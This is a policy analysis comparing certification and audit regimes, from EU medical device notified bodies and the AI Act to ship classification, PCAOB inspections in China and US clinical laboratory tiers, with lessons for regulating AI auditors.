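The best-documented case of auditors competing across borders is the certification of medical devices in the EU. Under directives from the 1990s, the maker of almost any device riskier than a bandage needed a certificate from a notified body, an auditor that a member state's government designated and supervised. The maker could choose a notified body in any member state, and the certificate let it put a CE mark on the device and sell it in all of them. A government that was strict with its notified bodies could make them lose business while doing little to protect its patients,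 because devices certified in other states could still be sold there.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose a German body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

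The PIP breast implant scandal is better evidence that the rules were weak than that PIP sought a lenient certifier. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was large and well regarded. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. In some of the victims' lawsuits, French courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent, while the company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

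Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* found more direct evidence of leniency in 2012. They posed as the makers of an artificial hip whose design resembled that of a recalled model, and a notified body in Slovakia was prepared to certify it. The test shows that at least one certifier was lenient, but not how many manufacturers sought one out.

### Stricter designation and the queue for certificates

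The EU tightened supervision in 2013, before it replaced the directives. Experts from the European Commission and other member states began to join national authorities' assessments of notified bodies, so a government could no longer quietly approve a weak one. The number of notified bodies for devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to just under 60 in 2018.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then required all notified bodies to apply for designation again. They needed more in-house clinical expertise and had to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. The regulation also required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale, so the bodies had to requalify just as their workload rose sharply. The first designation came in January 2019, and only about 20 bodies had been designated when the regulation began to apply in May 2021.

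| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 80 | Old directives |
| 2018 | Just under 60 | Old directives |
| May 2021 | About 20 | 2017 regulation on devices |
| March 2023 | 39 | 2017 regulations on devices and diagnostic tests |
| January 2026 | 53 | 2017 regulations on devices and diagnostic tests |

The last two figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey the European Commission paid for. The low figure for 2021 overstates how many certifiers failed the new test, because many were still waiting for a decision, some had merged or chosen not to apply, and Brexit had removed the British ones.

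For device makers, a long wait for a certifier was little better than losing the certifier altogether. Companies told the industry group MedTech Europe in a 2022 survey that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. The Commission counted almost 23,000 certificates still valid under the old directives, most due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates.

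The EU had already delayed the regulation by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it responded by extending the old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a maker had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. The extension kept products available to hospitals, but it also let some devices stay on sale with certificates issued under the old directives until more than 18 years after the PIP scandal.

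### A partial recovery

The certifiers' capacity has grown since then. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 bodies designated for medical devices were accepting new clients at the end of 2025. They had issued 9,259 first-time certificates under the device regulation, about three times as many as in March 2023, though a few bodies changed how they counted in between.

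Applications rose from 12,125 to 31,101 over the same period. Nearly 5,800 of them arrived between the end of February and the end of June 2024, around the deadline that makers had to meet to keep their old certificates. The total then rose by only about 4,600 over the next 18 months. A compulsory scheme for AI audits could bring a similar surge if every developer had to comply on the same day.

Manufacturers now cause some of the delay, because the deadline is years away and many have little reason to hurry. The same survey found that 48 bodies had clients asking to submit their technical files late, and most of those bodies said this disrupted their schedules. Twenty-two bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving all the relevant devices to the new rules.

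It is harder to tell whether certification has become faster, because only 17 of the 53 bodies have a system that can report how long it takes. Nobody can say with much confidence whether devices have become safer either. The EU learned how many certifiers would remain under its stricter rules only after it had set the date on which everyone would need one.

### What the EU AI Act asks of notified bodies

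The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has national authorities designate outside certifiers, whose certificates are valid across the EU. However, it requires outside certification for far fewer systems than its long list of "high-risk" uses suggests.

- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, need a notified body unless the provider follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has formally endorsed) or equivalent EU specifications. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the notified body's job.
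- **Other listed high-risk uses**, including recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, don't need one. The provider assesses its own system.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's usual assessment, which may or may not involve a notified body.
- **General-purpose models**, including frontier models, don't need one either. The Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

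The EU therefore has no designation for frontier evaluators to seek, even in a lenient country. AI auditors could choose among member states mainly for work on biometrics and regulated products.

The amount of that work will depend on progress on standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. If the rest arrive in time, makers of biometric systems will be able to assess their own systems; otherwise, they will all need a notified body at once. Certifiers have to decide whether to hire AI specialists before they know which will happen.

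### Few designated bodies and later deadlines

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act by late 2026 is uncertain but probably very small. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the certification company DEKRA announced in March that the Dutch accreditor had made it the first organisation accredited to assess such systems. A member state must still designate an accredited body and notify the Commission before the body's certificates count.

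National governments were late in setting up the authorities that do this. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, some member states had not formally designated theirs. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house only in the summer of 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies. Team-NB, the association of device notified bodies, complains that legislators let almost two years pass "largely unused". In 2025 it warned that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could seriously hinder the act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier route to designation, but the delays it describes are real.

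The EU has since postponed the rules that create demand for these bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date of the rules for biometrics and the other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reasons are late standards and missing national authorities.

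Other changes reduce the eventual demand as well as delaying it. The omnibus moves machinery from the main assessment system to its own sector's rules. It also lets a provider keep selling a design that was on the market before the new rules apply, without extra certification, until the provider changes the design significantly. A company with a biometric product nearly ready so has good reason to launch it before December 2027. This exemption may not last long for AI, because developers update software much more often than manufacturers redesign physical products such as hip implants.

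The omnibus makes entry easier for certifiers that already hold a designation, which should shorten the queue but favours them over newcomers. Where the product law allows it, a certifier can make a single application for both its product and AI designations, and one designated under several product laws needs to apply for AI only once. A specialist in testing AI with no product designation has to satisfy the authorities from scratch.

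The omnibus also gives existing product bodies a temporary power to assess AI, which may run out too soon. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the regulation, limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products apply. The operative article is less clear, because it sets 28 January 2028 as the deadline for applying for full designation but doesn't specify that the power lapses then. If it does lapse, and authorities take as long to designate bodies for AI as they did for medical devices, makers could again face a deadline with too few certifiers.

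### The risk in mutual recognition

Mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts approvals granted in another, especially helps small auditors because they can enter several markets for one fixed cost. But the scheme is only as strict as its least strict approver, because auditors can choose where to apply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the EU's 27 member states has a 5% chance of supervising its certifiers badly in a given year, independently of the others. An auditor looking for a lenient state would then have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) of finding at least one. With only five states, the chance would be about 23%. If joint assessments cut each state's risk to 1%, the auditor's chance of finding a lenient state among all 27 would fall to about 24%. This is why the EU needed to oversee national supervisors once it made certificates from one state valid in the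 others.

EU countries already organize their AI authorities differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus has given the main roles under the EU AI Act to its communications commissioner, while Finland has spread them among several existing authorities. These arrangements could lead to different levels of expertise, but they don't show which country will be stricter.

The EU limits certifiers' ability to shop between countries for a lenient accreditor. Since 2010, a certifier has normally had to apply to the national accreditor of the country where it is established, and accreditors may not compete with each other. A multinational can still choose which of its subsidiaries applies, an option a two-person firm doesn't have. DEKRA, which has its headquarters in Germany, obtained its AI accreditation in the Netherlands. It has long run a large certification business there, so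 this isn't evidence that it was seeking leniency.

Ending mutual recognition can also push work abroad. When Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, British notified bodies lost the right to certify products for it. BSI, one of the largest, had prepared by setting up a notified body in the Netherlands and moving its clients' EU certificates there. It moved the work to keep its access to the EU market, not to get easier rules.

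British AI auditors could face a similar problem. DSIT suggested that certifying assurance processes against global standards could improve auditors' access to foreign markets. A certificate would help where buyers are free to accept it, but it wouldn't make a British firm a notified body, because the AI Act requires notified bodies to be established in a member state unless the EU has an agreement with their country.

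### Ships that choose their own regulator

In shipping, owners can choose their regulator as well as their inspector. Each merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that is responsible for its safety. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registers are open to foreign owners, account for well over 40% of the world fleet by carrying capacity. Many flag states delegate inspections to classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards and check whether ships meet them. The shipowner pays the society and can try another if the first is too demanding.

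The tanker *Erika* flew the Maltese flag, and in 1998 it moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. In December 1999, weeks after a RINA survey, it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. French courts convicted RINA along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, and the country's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The ship kept sailing after the change of society even though it was badly corroded, but the case doesn't establish that the owner changed societies to avoid repairs.

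Governments kept open registers and private inspection, but ports check the results. European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982 under an agreement known as the Paris Memorandum. They detain unsafe ships and publish how each flag and society performs. Ships with a poorly performing flag or society face more inspections, which gives owners a reason to avoid lenient ones. The leading societies also agreed that a ship can't change society to escape overdue repairs.

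The market under these controls is highly concentrated. The dozen or so members of the International Association of Classification Societies cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. In 2009, the association promised clearer membership criteria and wider access to its technical work after the European Commission investigated whether it was keeping rivals out.

AI regulators could copy the port inspections for some kinds of audit. A government institute could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on a model before release, wherever the auditor was based. A review of a developer's staff, security and internal decisions would be much harder to repeat, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

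### American audits of companies in China

A licensed auditor can sign off on work that other people do abroad. In 2010 the PCAOB warned about small US firms that signed the accounts of companies operating almost entirely in China. At least 40 firms with fewer than five partners and fewer than ten professional staff had done this in a little over two years. The PCAOB was concerned that some relied on local firms or hired assistants without properly supervising them. Investors saw an American auditor's signature and could not easily tell who had checked the accounts.

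Larger Chinese companies usually used auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong, including members of the Big Four networks. Those firms also had to register with the PCAOB and accept inspections. Chinese authorities blocked the inspections for years, citing sovereignty and state secrets. But the firms stayed registered, so investors relied on auditors whose work the PCAOB couldn't examine.

Punishing the auditors achieved little. The SEC brought a case against the Big Four's Chinese firms for withholding audit documents, which the firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand over. In 2014 a judge ordered a six-month suspension, but a year later the SEC settled for $500,000 from each firm and didn't bar them from practice. Barring them would have left many companies without an auditor.

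Congress made more progress by threatening the auditors' clients. The coffee chain Luckin admitted in 2020 that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars of sales. Later that year, Congress voted to ban trading in any company whose auditor the PCAOB had been unable to inspect for three years in a row, and it subsequently shortened the period to two. About 200 companies were at risk. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

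Eight audits are too few to judge all Chinese auditors, and inspectors deliberately choose risky audits. But broader research suggests that inspectors' access affects audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors of US-listed companies issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls if they were open to PCAOB inspection. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

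### Sending AI tests to subcontractors

Much AI testing needs only an internet connection to the model, so an approved evaluator could easily send the work abroad. Outsourcing is already normal in medical device certification. A survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that outside contractors did 23% of notified bodies' assessment work, measured in full-time posts, at the end of 2025. That share was falling, and the survey doesn't record which countries the contractors work in.

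An evaluator may send work abroad for legitimate reasons, such as needing native speakers to test whether a model's safeguards work in Hausa or Thai. The danger is that an approved firm signs a report on work that neither it nor its regulator could properly check.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, an IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist but would remain fully responsible for the whole. The subcontractor would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. These rules would make it harder to use cheap, unqualified staff abroad. They might not be enough if a foreign government refused to let American officials see the subcontractor's records, as China did with audit files.

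Frontier evaluation is also becoming harder to send abroad. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI need access to internal systems and staff, and a developer is unlikely to give that access to an unknown contractor in another country. Remote work will probably remain common in ordinary assurance, where clients' secrets are less sensitive.

### Clients who relocate

A developer gains little by moving its headquarters if the law applies wherever it sells. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's act covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output. The FRONTIER Act would also apply to developers in interstate or foreign commerce, whether or not they are based in the United States.

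Clients abroad still have to comply with European rules if they want European customers, as is the case with medical devices. At the end of 2025, 52% of the clients of the bodies that certify medical devices for the EU market were outside the EU.

A client can also stay out of the market altogether. In a 2022 survey by the trade group MedTech Europe, about half of the companies said they were giving the EU lower priority as the place to launch new devices. The group surveyed its own industry during a dispute over the rules, so the result may overstate what companies actually did. In 2024 Meta also decided not to release a model that could process images in the EU market, citing unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was not about auditors.

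This threat is weaker for a frontier developer than for a small device maker. A company that makes one specialised catheter may not recover the cost of a European certificate, whereas a frontier developer would give up hundreds of millions of potential users to avoid an audit that costs a tiny fraction of its revenue. A law based on sales may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but it would not apply to a foreign developer with no American business.

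### Calling the work something else

Relabelling an audit costs much less than moving it abroad. A firm can offer a "readiness review", a "red-teaming exercise" or "advice" to a client that only wants private reassurance. Californian law allows this because its registration rule covers only audits of controls that state law requires. Families who adopted from countries outside the Hague Convention similarly avoided its rules. But relabelling doesn't work when the law requires an audit, because the client then needs a report that the government will accept.

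In a compulsory scheme, the client therefore more often does the relabelling, by describing its product as one that doesn't need an audit. New York City's audit law covers only hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do so. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the rest probably used no such tool, and others may have broken the law, so the study can't show how many skipped an audit because they decided the law didn't cover their tools. But auditors in New York got much less work than the number of large employers there would suggest.

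The EU's omnibus may lead to something similar for AI in products. A component can make an AI system high-risk if it is intended to prevent or reduce dangers to health and safety, and the provider determines what it is intended for. The EU now excludes components used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. A manufacturer could try to describe a borderline feature as one of these, but the description alone isn't enough, because a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

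### How much AI auditing has moved abroad

There seems to be no documented case of an AI auditor moving abroad, or seeking approval there, to avoid accreditation. That is weak evidence that it won't happen, because the main requirements in Illinois, California and the EU all start in December 2027 or later. Plenty of AI evaluation already crosses borders for other reasons. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests American companies' models because those are the companies building frontier models.

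Governments may be more likely to shut foreign evaluators out than to lose domestic ones. The licensing provisions of the July FRONTIER Act contain no nationality test, but they leave much of the detail to regulations, and officials could add security conditions that few foreign organisations could meet. Existing law could also keep foreign evaluators out. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. A rule issued in January 2025 would have applied export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

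Some restrictions are reasonable. An evaluator with inside access could steal a model or reveal how to defeat its safeguards, and a realistic test of whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon may require classified information. Governments rarely share such information with foreign citizens, however competent.

A ban on all foreign evaluators would still hurt such a small field. OpenAI named only four embedded assessors in November, and a strict nationality rule could exclude Apollo Research or many of its staff. Restricting foreign evaluators' access to particular information would do less damage than excluding them entirely. For instance, a foreign evaluator might be barred from classified weapons tests but still examine whether a model deceives its developer.

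## Clinical laboratories: certification in tiers

American medical laboratories have worked under a tiered scheme since 1992. Almost every site that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a federal certificate, but only sites that do the harder tests face regular inspection. Between 1993 and 2021 the number of certified laboratories doubled, while the number in the inspected tiers halved.

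Clinical laboratories, like AI evaluators, sell test results whose accuracy the customer can't easily judge. Several private accreditors compete to inspect laboratories, while adoption agencies had such competition only briefly.

### The errors behind the law

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that laboratories were misreading Pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer, and that one patient had died after such an error. Congress held hearings and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the next year. According to *The Influence of CLIA ’88 on Physician Office Laboratories* (Born and Thran 1998), the health department had told Congress the law was unnecessary. The department was already revising the older rules, which already covered every laboratory cited for unacceptable work. Congress nevertheless extended regulation to most doctors' offices,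 which had previously been exempt.

Regulators took much longer to deal with the original problem. They did not begin regular proficiency tests for the people who read Pap smears until 2005, according to GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006). For the first two years, laboratories whose staff failed faced no penalty as long as they completed the testing.

### What each tier demands

The scheme sorts tests by complexity, and a laboratory needs a certificate that covers the hardest test it performs.

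| Tier | Example | Staff | Routine inspection | Proficiency testing | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waived | Dipstick urine test | No requirements | None | None | Flat fee every two years |
| Microscopy during a visit | Examining urine under a microscope | A doctor, dentist or similar practitioner | None | None | Flat fee every two years |
| Moderate complexity | Automated blood count | Minimum qualifications and training | Every two years | Usually three times a year | Rise with the volume and range of tests; inspection costs extra |
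| High complexity | Pap smear | Stricter qualifications | Every two years | Usually three times a year | As for moderate complexity |

A test qualifies for a waiver if it is simple and carries an insignificant risk of a wrong result. Since 1997, any test cleared for home use has qualified automatically. Officials score other tests from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, including the knowledge they require, the preparation of materials and the judgement needed to interpret the result. Tests with a total score of 12 or less are classed as moderate complexity, and those with a higher score as high complexity.

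Proficiency testing is the most direct check on accuracy. An outside provider sends samples to the laboratory without revealing their contents. The laboratory tests them alongside its patients' samples and returns its results for grading. CLIA requires this every quarter, with exceptions for particular tests, but the regulator set the frequency at three times a year for almost all tests. GAO concluded that this did not comply with the law.

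### One small office's choice

Suppose that in 1993, when blood counts and throat swabs were both moderate-complexity tests, two family doctors in a small town run 1,500 of them a year. After paying for materials and staff time, they earn $6 per test, or $9,000 a year. The dollar figures in this example are invented.

Full certification would cost them $12,000 a year in fees, proficiency samples, quality checks and record-keeping, so they would lose $3,000. They would need 2,000 tests a year to break even. A ten-doctor group that ran 10,000 tests would earn $60,000 and keep $40,000 even if compliance cost it $20,000.

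The two doctors could instead get a certificate of waiver, keep doing simple urine and glucose tests, and send blood counts and throat swabs to an outside laboratory. They could also stop testing altogether and only collect samples, which requires no certificate. *CLIA's Impact on the Availability of Laboratory Services* (1995), a study by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that outside laboratories usually returned results within 24 hours. But a child with a sore throat would wait a day for a result the office used to give during the visit.

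Some small offices do choose full certification. CMS, the federal health insurance agency that runs CLIA, counted 5,809 laboratories that performed 2,000 or fewer tests a year and took the government's own inspection route (*Compliance Laboratories by Certification Schedule (Non-Exempt Only)*, 2023). These made up 37% of all laboratories on that route, and 4,341 of them were in doctors' offices.

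### Doctors' offices that stopped testing

Many offices made the cheaper choice in the 1990s and cut back on testing. In 1995, Born and Thran analysed a survey of practices that had been performing the more complex tests in 1991. Of the 797 that responded, 55% said they had dropped some tests because of CLIA, and another 9% had dropped all of them. Only about 7% had cut back for other reasons.

Small practices cut back on testing the most. Twelve per cent of doctors working alone had stopped testing entirely because of CLIA, compared with 3% of single-specialty groups. In rural areas, 73% of practices had dropped at least some tests.

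The government had expected the new rules to raise the share of primary-care office laboratories performing only waived tests from 1% to only 3%. *Impact of CLIA on Physician Office Laboratories in Rural Washington State* (Roussel, 1996) surveyed 414 rural family doctors and received usable answers covering about three-quarters of them. The waived-only share rose from 1% to 34% among laboratories in independent family practices, and from 0% to 57% among those in towns with fewer than 2,500 people.

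Those figures don't include some of the cuts. Roussel identified 34 laboratories that remained in the moderate tier, and even among these, the average number of the survey's 15 tests they offered fell from 11.7 to 9.2.

Both surveys have weaknesses. Born and Thran relied on doctors' own explanations for cutting back, and the American Medical Association and other medical groups sponsored their survey. It also couldn't detect practices that had started testing since 1991. Roussel didn't separate the effect of CLIA from the growth of managed care, in which insurers often decide where patients get tests. Random surveys by the American Medical Association found that the share of doctors testing in their offices rose from 45% in 1989 to 54% in 1993, then fell to 49% in 1995. If those figures are right, office testing was still slightly more common in 1995 than in 1989, before the rules took effect.

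HHS OIG, which studied the question at the government's request, reached a more reassuring conclusion. It contacted 232 practices, including 56 rural ones that had told regulators they would stop testing, and none had trouble getting tests for their patients. Eighteen practices had closed a laboratory and eight had opened one. Eleven of the closures were mainly due to government rules, but those rules covered workplace safety and doctors' financial interests as well as CLIA. HHS OIG could not interview 44 other rural practices in its sample because they had closed, merged or moved, so it may have missed some of the worst-affected places.

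The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because HHS OIG looked at whether patients could get tests, not how quickly or conveniently. Among practices that had cut back, 78% told Born and Thran that sending patients elsewhere delayed diagnosis or treatment. About 45% said at least one patient in the past year had never gone for the test.

### More laboratories, fewer inspections

CMS's *CLIA Historical Numbers* (2022) has data on the tiers for almost three decades. The table excludes laboratories covered by state programmes that replace the federal one. "Inspected" laboratories are those certified for moderate- or high-complexity tests.

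| Year | All laboratories | Inspected | Microscopy | Waived only | Waived share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 152,250 | 68,513 | 16,443 | 67,294 | 44% |
| 1995 | 145,124 | 57,004 | 23,089 | 65,031 | 45% |
| 2000 | 163,764 | 42,060 | 35,760 | 85,944 | 52% |
| 2010 | 215,057 | 35,268 | 37,795 | 141,994 | 66% |
| 2019 | 256,114 | 33,212 | 30,570 | 192,332 | 75% |
| 2021 | 310,130 | 34,013 | 29,759 | 246,358 | 79% |

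The inspected part of the market shrank, although the market as a whole did not, and more than three-quarters of that decline came before 2000. Some of the early decline was only on paper, because in late 1994 the regulator cancelled about 6,400 registrations over unpaid fees. But the inspected part continued to shrink, and doctors' offices accounted for 80% of its decline between 1995 and 2021. Over the same period, the number of doctors' offices with only a waiver tripled from about 29,000 to 90,000.

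The shift happened partly because manufacturers had made testing devices smaller and easier to use, not only because laboratories were avoiding inspection. In 1992 only eight tests had waivers. By 2005 about 1,600 products did, covering at least 76 substances, according to Howerton, Anderson and colleagues in *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*. By then, the two doctors in the example could have resumed a rapid throat-swab test under a waiver, because the test had moved into the waived tier.

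Roussel first presented her results in June 1993, when the waived list was still very short, so new waivers can't explain the cuts she found. The loss of 13,000 inspected laboratories between 1993 and 1996 also came before home-use tests gained automatic waivers. Many of those laboratories may have moved to the microscopy tier, which regulators introduced in 1993 to ease the burden on doctors. That tier gained about 9,000 sites over the same three years. Technology probably accounts for more of the later shift. COVID-19 testing presumably caused the increase of 54,000 waived sites between 2019 and 2021.

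Counting sites also exaggerates how much testing went uninspected. Howerton and colleagues found that waived-only sites made up 58% of the total but performed less than 10% of the tests. Hospital and independent laboratories performed about 4.6 billion non-waived tests in 1997, nearly nine times as many as doctors' offices, according to figures published by the National Academies. Born and Thran thought that moving tests from small offices to large laboratories had probably made each test cheaper, though patients and doctors faced more travel and delay.

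A count of AI auditors could mislead in the same way. If a tier with light requirements attracted hundreds of small firms, the total could rise while the number able to test a frontier model fell.

### Whether inspection made tests more accurate

There is little good evidence on this. GAO analysed proficiency tests from 1999 to 2003, counting a laboratory as failing if its performance was unsatisfactory in two consecutive rounds or two out of three. It grouped laboratories by who inspected them, which roughly indicates their type.

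Failures rose from 4.1% to 6.8% of laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), and from 6.6% to 7.8% of those inspected by the Joint Commission. Both accreditors mainly inspect hospital laboratories. Failures fell among laboratories inspected by state agencies and by COLA, an accreditor that mostly serves doctors' offices.

GAO recognised that the improvement in doctors' offices may not be real. An office that moves to waived tests no longer takes proficiency tests, so the average improves if the weakest offices leave. COLA's chief executive replied that serious faults had declined in laboratories COLA had inspected repeatedly, according to CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* (2006). Following the same laboratories over time is a better method, but a laboratory can learn to pass inspections without becoming more accurate.

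Waived sites take no proficiency tests, so nobody can compare their accuracy with that of inspected laboratories. They have almost no duties beyond following the manufacturer's instructions. An early CMS pilot study found that half of the laboratories performing waived tests lacked the instructions or didn't follow them.

Inspectors then visited 4,214 waived sites across the country between 2002 and 2004. Howerton and colleagues reported that 21% did not run the quality checks in the instructions, 12% lacked the current instructions and 6% skipped follow-up tests that the instructions required. Five per cent were performing tests that their certificate didn't allow. The inspectors chose the sites themselves, so these rates may not apply to all waived sites. Nobody systematically recorded whether patients were harmed.

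High staff turnover was part of the problem, as the people doing the tests had changed in the previous year at 43% of the sites. CMS continued to visit about 2% of waived laboratories a year to identify and help fix problems, but later ended the programme, according to the laboratory magazine CLN.

### Accreditors that compete for laboratories

A laboratory in the upper tiers can usually choose to be inspected by either a state agency or a private accreditor. CMS approves an accreditor if its requirements are at least equivalent to CLIA's, and must review that approval at least every six years. A laboratory that passes the accreditor's inspection gets a certificate of accreditation. The certificate gives it deemed status, which means that under the federal rules published in eCFR it is "deemed to meet applicable CLIA requirements".

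The accreditors offer different kinds of inspection. CAP sends volunteers from other laboratories it accredits, while COLA and the Joint Commission use their own staff. ACHC, a smaller rival, advertises a "collaborative and educational" approach with "outstanding customer service". Between 1995 and 2021, the number of laboratories CAP accredited rose from 4,933 to 6,677, while the Joint Commission's number fell from 6,455 to 2,119. CMS attributes part of such changes to the removal of duplicate entries.

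Laboratories do not depend on a single accreditor, and the state agency remains available if a private accreditor leaves. An older version of the rules, *Subpart E*, also lets a laboratory that loses its accreditation keep its certificate for up to 45 days, unless CMS acts sooner. But an accreditor that finds too many faults risks losing a customer.

### Leniency and the federal response

GAO found several signs of leniency in 2006. State agencies could give a laboratory at most two weeks' notice of an inspection, but the Joint Commission had been giving four weeks, CAP an average of seven and COLA twelve. One CAP inspector described a pathologist who had tidied up and signed about three months of quality-control records the night before a visit.

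CAP's use of volunteer inspectors raised further doubts. Two-thirds of volunteers who had recently inspected a laboratory had received no formal training in the preceding three to five years. Volunteers typically inspected only about one laboratory a year, often in a team led by their own boss. Until April 2006, CAP's rules did not prevent competitors from inspecting each other or asking for business afterwards.

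The most useful evidence came from state inspectors, who rechecked laboratories that private accreditors had recently inspected. Between 1999 and 2003, 64 of their 1,371 reviews (about 5%) found serious faults that the accreditor had missed. That rate understates the problem because some reviewers accompanied the original inspectors and discussed findings with them, and only six of the 64 came from these joint visits.

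In federal reviews of state agencies, joint visits found missed faults in one case out of 826, while separate visits found them in 13 out of 274, or about 5%. State agencies don't compete for customers as accreditors do, yet they missed serious faults at a broadly similar rate. The two sets of reviews used different reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that competition alone made accreditors lenient. Inspectors of both kinds often saw their job as teaching laboratories rather than policing them.

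Supervision of the accreditors was weak too. CMS's review of COLA's approval was about three years overdue, which officials blamed on a staff shortage. Yet the programme had a surplus of about $70 million from laboratories' fees, which it couldn't use because of agency-wide staffing limits. Over 9,000 laboratories faced proposed sanctions between 1998 and 2004, but CMS imposed them on only 501. Most of the others corrected their faults during a grace period.

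CMS implemented ten of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to GAO's later record. It limited advance notice of inspections to two weeks, trained inspectors to report faults consistently and exempted the programme from the staffing limits. CAP and the Joint Commission had already started unannounced visits to most of the hospital laboratories they inspect. CMS refused to require quarterly proficiency testing or to make nearly all of its reviews of accreditors independent.

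It also declined to require posters telling laboratory workers how to complain, even though monthly complaints to CAP had doubled after CAP introduced such posters. Complaints can reveal what inspections miss. At a Maryland hospital laboratory, a complaint helped expose problems that staff had concealed from inspectors.

Accreditors continued to miss faults. CAP TODAY (2015), CAP's own magazine, reported that government reviewers found serious faults that CAP's inspectors had missed at 17% of the 103 laboratories they revisited in fiscal year 2013. The usual rate was below 10%, and 20% would have triggered a formal review of CAP's approval. Many of the disagreements concerned missing staff records, so they don't necessarily mean patients got wrong results. CMS renewed CAP's approval for another six years in March 2015.

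Public information about the accreditors is also published late. In September 2025, CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) announced the agency's annual report on them, which covered fiscal year 2021.

### The FDA's attempt to regulate each test

CLIA certifies the laboratory, but laboratories also develop their own tests. A hospital might develop a genetic test for a rare disease that no manufacturer sells a kit for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had long claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them as devices, in stages over four years.

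The FDA's main estimate was that the final rule would cost about $1.3 billion a year and bring about $3.5 billion in benefits, mainly from fewer wrong test results. Both estimates had very wide ranges. Its earlier proposal would have cost about $5.9 billion a year. The final rule would cost less partly because the FDA agreed not to require approval for most tests already in use, which also gave existing tests an advantage over new ones.

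Smith, Carricaburu and Genzen (2024), in *The US FDA's proposed rule on laboratory-developed tests*, surveyed 503 customers of their employer, the national laboratory ARUP. Two-thirds worked in laboratories that ran their own tests. Of these, 84% expected the rule to harm their laboratory, 61% expected their laboratory to stop offering some tests, and only 3% thought it could afford the FDA's fees. ARUP had a stake in the outcome, and respondents answered before the FDA softened the proposal.

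A federal court struck the rule down in 2025, holding that these tests are services, not devices. The FDA then rescinded it, so nobody will find out how many tests it would have eliminated. *LDTs in Flux*, a 2026 article that opposes FDA regulation of these tests, argues for strengthening CLIA instead. The laboratories' forecast wasn't necessarily right just because the government badly underestimated how many offices would cut back in the 1990s.

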